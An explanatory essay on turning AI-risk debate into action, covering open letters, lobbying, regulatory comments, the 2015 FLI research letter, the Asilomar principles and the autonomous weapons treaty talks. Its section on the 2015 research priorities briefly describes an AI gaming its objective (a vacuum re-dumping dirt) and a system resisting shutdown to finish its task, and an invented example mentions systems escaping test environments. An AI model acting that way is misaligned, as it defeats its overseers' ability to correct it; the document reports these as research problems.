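# From debate to action on AI risk: open letters, lobbying, promises and treaties, and what they achieved

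## Ways of acting on AI risk, and how to tell whether they worked

Since about 2015, researchers, companies, campaigners and governments have tried to turn arguments about artificial intelligence into research programmes, public appeals, company promises, laws and treaties. They disagree about what the technology will bring. Its supporters expect faster science, better medicine and economic growth. Its critics, some of whom build it, point to discrimination and lost jobs, and warn that it could help people make weapons or break into computers, and that humans could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Many people expect both the benefits and the harms, and governments have changed which they stress. Around the time of the first international AI summit, in 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk". At the Paris summit in 2025,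 her successor, J. D. Vance, said he would speak about "AI opportunity" and not about safety. Bommasani (2025) compares the two speeches in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*.

### Routes from argument to action

People who want something done about AI have eight main routes open to them, and most of these compel nobody.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
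| Research funding | Governments, companies, foundations, rich donors | Only the work that the grant pays for |
| Open letter: a public text, with many signatories, that asks a government, a company or a profession to do something | Anyone who can gather signatures | Nothing |
| Expert advice: testimony, panels, answers to official consultations | Researchers and professional bodies; in many consultations, anyone | At most a hearing and a reply |
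| Lobbying: direct approaches to officials and legislators | Anyone in principle; mostly organisations with paid staff | Nothing |
| Election spending | Donors, within each country's limits | Nothing directly, but it can change who holds office |
| Voluntary commitment: a public promise that no court can enforce | Companies and states | Nothing in court |
| National law | Legislatures, and agencies to which they delegate power | Conduct within the country, on pain of penalties |
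| Treaty | States | Duties on the states that join |

An action without legal force can still work if the people taking it have something their target needs. Axios, in *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024), contrasted two open letters from 2023. One asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI development and got wide news coverage, but no pause followed. The other came from nearly every employee of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They demanded his return and got it. Employees are harder for a board to ignore than famous signatories because the company can't run without them.

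Industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay that urges people worried about AI to put more effort into advocacy. Greater access does not guarantee influence, though. A US project that followed 98 lobbying issues found that money was a weak predictor of success and that business was only slightly more successful than other groups. Election spending, by contrast, aims to influence who takes office. In the US, this is done mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

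Expert advice has a little legal force in the United States. Before a federal agency makes a binding rule, it must normally publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone and consider them. For about a decade, the Supreme Court has also treated responding to comments as part of the required procedure (Levin 2025, *Yale Law Journal Forum*). An agency may still reject every suggestion if it gives adequate reasons. The Trump administration has also curtailed public participation in rulemaking in "broad and novel ways", according to *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz 2026).

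National law regulates a company's conduct most closely, but only inside the country. In a federal system, it can also override the laws of individual states, which American lawyers call preemption. A treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, which means formally agreeing to be bound after signing. Some negotiations also require consensus, so any participating country can block a decision. One example is the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

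### The five-step scale

An effort's result can fall on any of five steps, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Attention: the press, the public or officials discuss the demand.
2. Official agenda: a government, a parliament or an international body takes it up formally, in a hearing, an inquiry or a negotiation.
3. Public promise: a company or a government says openly that it will act, but no court can hold it to its word.
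4. Binding rule: a law, a regulation or a treaty in force imposes duties.
5. Changed conduct: companies, armies or agencies behave differently from before.

In an invented example, three hundred engineers sign an open letter asking their government to make AI companies report, within three days, any system that breaks out of its test environment. The letter gets attention when newspapers cover it for a week. Its demand reaches the official agenda when a parliamentary committee calls two of the engineers to testify. The country's largest AI companies then publicly promise to report such cases voluntarily. A year later, parliament passes a binding rule that makes the reports compulsory. The fifth step, a change in conduct, comes only if companies then disclose breakouts they used to keep quiet; otherwise the result stays at the fourth.

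Real efforts can skip steps. The OpenAI employees' letter went from attention to changed conduct within days, with no law anywhere in between.

The scale has a forerunner in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), in which the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink distinguished five stages of influence for international campaigns: creating an issue and getting it on the agenda, changing what states and international organisations say, changing their procedures, changing policy, and changing behaviour. In a volume edited by Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, Sikkink returns to the list and warns that, at the last stage, campaigners who produce new information can make a problem look worse when it has only become more visible. She and Keck named this effect the information paradox. In the invented country, recorded breakouts would probably rise in the first year of the law. A critic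 could take the rise as proof that the law had failed, when it might be the first sign that companies were complying.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Knowing which step a result reached does not show who caused it. Suppose the ministry in the invented country had drafted its reporting rule six months before the letter, after a system got into a hospital's records. The law would still have come after the letter, and the engineers might sincerely believe that they had brought it about. Nobody can know what the letter added, because that would require seeing the same year without it.

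*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes further complications in real politics. Influence runs through several channels at once: private lobbying, public campaigns, the selection of decision-makers, and the influence business has simply because governments want its investment. Groups also work against each other, so one that gets nothing it asked for may still have prevented something worse. And when a proposal passes with hardly any lobbying, lobbyists may already have shaped it before it was published. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research that finds the same pattern in the United States, where organised groups influence rules both before and during the formal comment stage.

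Asking participants how much influence they had is of limited use. Some groups exaggerate their influence to impress their members, while others play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, Dür notes, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power. Officials tend to say that nobody influenced them. AI campaigns that depend on donations seem more likely to exaggerate their influence than to play it down.

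Researchers have tried several ways around these problems. Process-tracing follows the chain of events from a group's request to the decision. It tends to underestimate influence, because private conversations leave gaps in the chain. Preference attainment compares what a group wanted with what it got. It tends to overestimate influence, because a government may have wanted the same thing for its own reasons. Dür advises combining methods. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, quoted in a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on the debate, doubt that any method will work and call the evaluation of advocacy "a form of trained judgment".

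In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, Betsill and Corell (2001) set a useful minimum standard for claiming influence: campaigners must have intentionally transmitted information that changed what negotiators did. An analyst therefore has to document both the message and the change in negotiators' behavior.

Wording can link a law to a group's proposal. If the law contains an odd phrase or a particular number that only that group proposed, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the match has to concern substance. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), a study of US Environmental Protection Agency rules, found that text-similarity software could not reliably tell an editorial change from a change in what a company must do.

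An official's account is better evidence of a group's influence than an organiser's, especially when the official has no reason to flatter the group. A polite mention of the group is weak evidence. In a study of 854 federal rules, cited by Fan and Yao, Alexander Love found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the rule in response. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

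A reversal is even stronger evidence that an action worked. In a reversal, a body announces one decision, a group makes a specific request, and the body does what the group asked before anything else of note happens. Sam Altman's return to OpenAI comes close to this pattern, but most results in AI policy do not, because they follow years of pressure from many sides.

Large samples do not solve the problem either. Fan and Yao broke 36 environmental rulemakings down into single obligations, such as a deadline or an emission limit, and matched 70,075 comments to them. Agencies revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5% of the others. Among obligations within the same rulemaking, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. The overall gap may exist simply because contested rules change more, whoever writes in. Most of the revised obligations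 had drawn no comment.

### What commenters put before AI regulators

No comparable count of outcomes exists for AI, but *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) measured an input, the evidence that commenters supply to US agencies. The team searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for terms such as "large language model" and kept 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. Each had led to some official response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets received 13,698 comments. The team dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. After it also removed unusable files and near-duplicates from mass campaigns, 2,664 comments remained.

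The researchers used a language model to extract the citations. It found between 81% and 90% of the citations in comments they had marked up by hand, depending on the form of the citation. They then sorted commenters into six types and sources into four (research articles, legal sources, government material and websites), and compared the types statistically, controlling for comment length.

Only individuals cited less than companies did. At equal length, a university's comment carried 2.4 times as many citations as a company's, a civil society group's 2.3 times, a government body's just over twice as many and a trade association's 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate companies did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues suspect a division of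 labour in which companies make assertions and leave the legal arguments to their trade associations.

They had also expected companies to cite their own research more than other commenters do, but found no reliable difference. Self-citation was common among all types of commenters, though 38 of the 779 commenters (13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade bodies) produced 54.8% of it. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% went to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review.

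Tran and colleagues interpret these patterns using the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between honest brokers, who widen a decision-maker's options, and issue advocates, who narrow them. They describe civil society groups as honest brokers and companies as issue advocates. Their data are not enough to show this, because a comment can cite forty sources that all support the same policy, and the team did not record which policy each comment favoured.

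The study also concludes that comments alone give little sign of "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control through the sheer volume and complexity of what they submit. That conclusion needs caution because a comparison at equal length cannot rule out such capture, and business was the largest group in the sample. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not measure influence, since many of the dockets never led to a regulation and they had no outcome to test. The same files might be used to look for sources that only one commenter cited and that later appeared in an agency's guidance. Such a match would be the same kind of evidence as traced wording.

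### Consensus statements from research conferences

An agency may have thousands of competing citations and still not know what the field as a whole believes. Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, argues that nobody can tell it. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led and 96 experts wrote, gathers it. Neither process is designed to bring experts to agreement on the points they dispute. Bommasani wants that job to go to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

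The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988. Its authors seek agreement through discussion, not votes. Where they cannot agree, they use standard terms for degrees of likelihood and record the dissent. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. For NeurIPS, Bommasani proposes smaller trials: a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to settle disputed questions, and conference debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

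The suggested topics are deliberately dry. One is which tests developers should use. The EU's AI Act requires some of them to test their models by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but no recognised body of experts has said which tests qualify. Another is the threshold at which rules begin to apply. President Biden's executive order on AI set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good proxy for risk.

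Many researchers would object that a conference exists for science, and that official positions on policy would politicise it. Bommasani answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, that its scope has always grown, and that it could keep to questions that depend on expertise, such as which tests to trust, and avoid the question of whether to regulate. The last reply is the most persuasive, but it is incomplete, because a threshold is a technical quantity that also decides which companies a law covers. Those companies employ many of the people who attend NeurIPS and pay for much of it. Bommasani would handle this with conflict-of-interest rules like those for peer review, but those rules have never had to withstand that kind of pressure. Bommasani also rejects the international summits as too political a venue, and a conference whose statements influenced regulation would attract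 some of the same politics.

Others object that AI researchers disagree too deeply for any of this to work. Bommasani replies that climate scientists disagreed vehemently too, and that people who differ about the future can still agree on how to measure the present. But critics of the IPCC say that its search for agreement leads it to favour expected outcomes and play down extreme ones, and Bommasani concedes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

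## The 2015 research letter and the Asilomar principles

In the earliest of these efforts, AI researchers published an open letter in January 2015 asking only for more research on making AI safe and useful. Within days, a donor had offered $10 million.

The letter came out of a private meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, invited people who were building AI to spend a long weekend there with economists, lawyers and philosophers. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the institute in 2014, and volunteers still did all its work. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, among the organisers. The institute kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing one another's statements without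 permission. In one session, speakers including Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, debated whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction.

By 11 January, over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which had supported the meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which carries the letter's text, now shows 11,251 signatures. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all signed, though they have since disagreed in public about how dangerous AI is. The letter was easy to agree with because its signatories recommended "expanded research" to make AI "robust and beneficial", and didn't ask anyone to stop building it or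 any government to regulate it.

### What the researchers wanted studied

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out the research list that accompanied the letter. In economics, they wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, studies of policies such as a basic income, and alternatives to GDP per head, which might misrepresent a heavily automated economy. In law, they asked who should be liable for accidents with self-driving cars. If such cars halved America's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths, they wrote, the makers might face 20,000 lawsuits. They also asked whether autonomous weapons could be defined precisely enough to ban them.

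"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divided the technical work into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification, and validity means making sure that the specification matches what people want. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could meet its specification by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means ensuring that people can correct a system that is already running.

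Control gets harder as systems become more capable. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which lack this tendency, and on machines that learn what people value by watching how they act. They argued that a modest research budget made sense if the chance of human-level AI was more than negligible, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. They did not claim that human-level AI was near.

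### The first grants

Musk's donation became public on 15 January. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk gives a reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Few open letters have such direct evidence of an effect, but this evidence is somewhat weakened because Musk had spoken at the meeting, signed the letter and already served as an adviser to CSER.

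Almost 300 teams applied for the first round. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced that the institute had picked 37 and planned to give them about $7 million over three years. About $6 million of this came from Musk. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the grant-maker added $1,186,000 because it saw more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. The institute reserved Musk's other $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

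Three of the teams worked on AI that infers human preferences from behaviour. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University wanted systems that recognise an unfamiliar situation and turn to humans for help. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, proposed systems that do what a human operator would have done in their place. Other grantees studied legal liability for autonomous machines, the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons. A new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy received $1.5 million.

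### How much of the field's growth it explains

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the programme's results after a year and a half. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers resulting from the programme and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. Open Philanthropy judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow, and thought nine more were promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. But eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and these people might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers presenting their existing work as safety research. Its doubts deserve some weight because it co-funded the programme and had reason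 to praise it.

The grants were also small. Many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. Some strong applicants withdrew, possibly because of the low budgets, and their withdrawal may partly explain why few projects dealt with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. All the leading AI companies now use deep learning to build their models, so much of today's safety research concerns a kind of system that few of the first grantees were studying.

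The best evidence of wider influence involves the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research. Open Philanthropy reported that an NSF programme director contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the letter, and that Russell then pressed for wording like the institute's in an NSF call for proposals. It concluded that academics such as Russell had more influence on these calls than it had thought, which suggests that the NSF used some of the wording. If so, the case comes close to meeting Betsill and Corell's minimum standard, which requires a documented message and a change in what officials did, although the account is second-hand. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to a military research programme on explainable AI but had no specific evidence.

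Interest in the subject was already growing before 2015. The main American AI society convened a panel on AI's long-term future in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. After 2015, Open Philanthropy and the AI companies spent far more on safety research than Musk had given, and rapid progress in AI gave researchers new reasons to worry.

The people the meeting brought together may have mattered more than the grants. Howie Lempel, who handled catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy, attended, and two months later the organisation named AI a priority. Daniel Dewey, another participant, helped run the grant competition and then took charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. Dario Amodei, who reviewed proposals, now heads the AI company Anthropic. But several of these people were already working on the subject. The 2015 programme probably made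 safety research more respectable in universities, and sooner, but most of the later growth had other causes.

### The 23 principles and California's endorsement

After paying for research, the Future of Life Institute tried to get the field to agree on how to conduct itself. In January 2017 it held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers collected existing views on how to manage AI, condensed them into a list and surveyed the attendees in advance. At the conference, small groups revised the list, sometimes writing rival versions of the same principle, and a final survey measured support for every version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

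The fifth Asilomar principle reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The eighteenth reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Researchers had already published a separate letter on that subject in July 2015. Under the twenty-second, AI that improves or copies itself must be "subject to strict safety and control measures."

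People who signed the principles did not always understand them the same way. One principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington, who signed, agreed with it as a scientist but feared that it implied an imminent danger and would distract people from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

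The California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces all 23 principles and "expresses its support" for them as guiding values. It requires only that copies of the resolution be sent to the member who proposed it. In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute added the legislature to its list of endorsers, alongside Musk and Stephen Hawking.

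Nobody in either house had voted against the resolution, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The committee was considering a nearly identical measure, which the Assembly then passed by 74 votes to 0, as Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records. The committee's analysis also lists four AI bills from the same year that would have created duties, an office or a working group. Legislators had already shelved two of them and postponed a third. The principles probably passed so easily because they didn't require anyone to do anything.

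### The precedent of 1975

Asilomar was already famous among scientists for a meeting on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974, a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to suspend such research until they understood the hazards better. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, call this pause the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. In February 1975, 150 scientists met at Asilomar with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

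The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released official guidelines for recombinant DNA research on 23 June 1976, which applied from that day to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH 1976). Other federal agencies that funded this research adopted them too, and by 1982 most companies were complying voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982).

The biologists badly wanted to restart the work they had stopped, and they had to accept burdensome guidelines to do so. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes a speech from an earlier Asilomar meeting in which Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower research. The AI researchers of 2017 had not paused any work, and the institute did not call for a pause until 2023. The biologists also depended on an agency that could attach conditions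 to their funding. No public body had that leverage over the AI companies, which paid for their own research.

The 1975 meeting's subject was also narrower. Berg believed that it succeeded because participants kept to plausible risks that technical experts could deal with, chiefly by containing new organisms behind physical and biological barriers. Such barriers cannot guarantee "shared prosperity", the fifteenth AI principle. Blue and Hogan report that many of the 1975 organisers met again in 2000, and that participants at that meeting concluded that the model no longer worked, partly because commercial interests had made scientific self-government less credible.

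The scientists of 1975 also had their own interests in mind. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg, who later wrote that they had feared "crippling restrictions" if the public debated their work. In an essay that the Center for Genetics and Society republished for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, critics argue that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually led to distrust.

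Blue and Hogan make a similar complaint about the 2017 conference. They say it shut out the public, strengthened industry's control and promoted longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to protecting people in the distant future. The first charge is the best supported, because attendance was by invitation only. They also say much of the conference was about ways to avoid regulation, but one of the session descriptions they quote is about how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI.

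### Do principles bind anyone?

By 2019, many other organisations had written their own principles. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 84 documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Most mentioned transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed on what the principles meant and who should act on them.

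Brent Mittelstadt argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that such agreement hides deeper disputes. Medicine also relies on broad principles, but doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and they have long-standing professional norms, tested ways of applying principles to cases, and licensing bodies and courts that can punish them. AI developers have little of this, and their employers' interests may conflict with those of users. A company can also rewrite its principles, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Vague drafting adds to the problem. Blue and Hogan point out that the Asilomar principle on privacy covers data people generate but not data others collect about them.

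Defenders reply that agreed wording gives later lawmakers something to start from. Even Blue and Hogan accept that the Asilomar list helped set the agenda for later frameworks. Its sixth principle says AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". Two years later the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, called for AI systems to be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". Engineers often use such phrases, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. The defenders have a better example in the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the drafters of the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty largely followed. Unlike a statement of values, though, a definition settles which systems a law covers.

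### The principles in 2026

Some of the principles now have counterparts in law, though Asilomar didn't necessarily cause them. For example, an EU law gives people enforceable rights to see and control their personal data, much as the twelfth principle recommends. The EU adopted that law in April 2016, nine months before the conference.

No treaty yet backs the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons. In September 2026, at a forum that the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored, ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiations. The principle on cooperation has not prevented competition either. The Future of Life Institute itself describes companies as racing to deploy AI in its introduction to a March 2026 declaration.

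The institute has also become stricter about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Its twenty-third principle permitted superintelligence if the developers served "widely shared ethical ideals" and all of humanity. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that this will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

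On the five-step scale, the 2015 letter reached changed conduct, but the change was small. Researchers started projects they would not otherwise have started, and the NSF probably altered a call for proposals. The Asilomar principles reached the official agenda in California. They fell short of a public promise because neither the legislators nor the signatories committed to anything specific.

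## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

The Asilomar principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons echoed campaigners, who have been asking governments since 2013 for a treaty that keeps such weapons under human control. Most governments now say they want one too. Yet in November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, a conference in Geneva again failed to open negotiations, because any one country could block the decision.

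### Campaigners, researchers and company founders

In April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. It asked governments to ban the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons" before armies acquired them. The same spring, one of its British members, Article 36, began to argue that every attack should be under "meaningful human control", a phrase that has stayed in the debate since.

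AI researchers joined the campaign in July 2015 with an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released at a conference in Buenos Aires. Their main argument was that if any major military power pressed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable". These weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or expensive materials, so the signatories expected armies to mass-produce them and terrorists, dictators and warlords to soon get them on the black market. They thought the technology would be ready "within years, not decades". They granted that replacing soldiers with machines could save soldiers' lives, but warned that it could make leaders quicker to go to war. They also worried that public anger about AI weapons could turn against the whole field of AI.

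The 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers called for a narrower ban than the campaign did, covering only "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human operators pick every target. The word "offensive" also seems to exempt the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles.

The institute later counted 4,502 AI and robotics researchers and 26,215 other people among the signatories. The researchers were about one in seven of those who signed, but their names mattered more because the warning depended on a judgment about what their field could soon build.

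In August 2017, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries published a second letter, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. The signatories included Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The founders only implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but newspapers reported the letter as a call for a ban. The founders also complained that the UN had cancelled the first meeting of its expert group on the subject, planned for the day the letter was published, because a few states had not paid their dues.

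### The convention and its expert group

The founders addressed their letter to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, explains that the treaty is a framework. Its rules are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and campaigners want a sixth. The CCW is attractive because its 128 member states include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The drawback is that decisions require consensus, and the members last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

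In November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch, CCW members agreed to hold informal talks on autonomous weapons. The campaign can't take all the credit, because Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, had also called that spring for countries to suspend work on such weapons. The researchers' letter came too late to have put the subject on the agenda, but it may have helped keep it there. In December 2016 the members replaced the informal talks with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, a decision they made by consensus, so there is no vote count.

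Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, trace what the group has achieved since it began work in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, which have no legal force. Under these principles, the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States that opposed a treaty could accept them because they added no new duties.

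At the CCW's review conference in 2021, most states wanted to go further. The meeting ended without agreement after Russia and the United States objected, Amnesty International UK reported at the time. In 2023, all the members agreed to ask the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed text, binding or not, so both sides could support the work without settling whether the result would be legally binding.

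### Votes in the General Assembly

With talks in Geneva moving slowly, supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly in New York, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote, although they are not legally binding. Austria and its co-sponsors put forward a resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025, and states voted on a fourth in October 2026.

The table gives the votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member. The 2023 count comes from the United Nations and the 2024 count from Human Rights Watch (2024). The next count comes from *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), by the campaign, now called simply Stop Killer Robots. The latest comes from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

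| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the expert group's text, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The full UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions.

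Support hardly changed over the four years. In 2023 states voted for a report, and in 2026 almost as many voted for negotiations. The 163 votes in 2026 were not necessarily all for a treaty, because the resolution did not say that the instrument had to be binding. The United States, which had voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, voted no in October 2026, together with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

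### The expert text of September 2026

From 2024, the expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft text as states commented on it. Bruun and colleagues show that many of the disputes over its wording determine which weapons an agreement would cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal". Most states wanted it removed because it might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, partly to exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain were among the states that thought adding "identify" would make the scope too narrow.

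The chair proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" to describe the human role, and most states endorsed it. The phrase combined the campaigners' word, "control", with "judgment", which the Pentagon had used in its own policy since 2012. This compromise did not settle whether existing law already requires such control. Austria and Pakistan held that it does so implicitly, and the United States replied that human control is useful only as guidance.

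In the early hours of 5 September 2026, the group adopted a final text. Human Rights Watch (2026) credits it with describing the weapons, affirming that complying with international law takes human control and judgment, and restricting systems that can't comply. But it also reports that after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the text lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts matter because an army can only use what its engineers have designed, and it will be hard to hold anyone responsible for a mistake if nobody can trace why a machine chose its target.

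Even so, 42 CCW members said in September 2025 that they were ready to start negotiations on the basis of the draft text. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 70, a majority of the membership, plus six states outside the CCW.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The decision fell to the CCW's next review conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

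Russia held up the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, a group that includes the European Union, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Once the debate began, most speakers favoured new law. By midweek, the campaign was announcing that *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a slightly weaker claim. The 98 were a majority of the states present, which numbered more than 120.

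The text then shrank over two days, mostly in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reconstructs the stages.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
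| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |
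| Final decision | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

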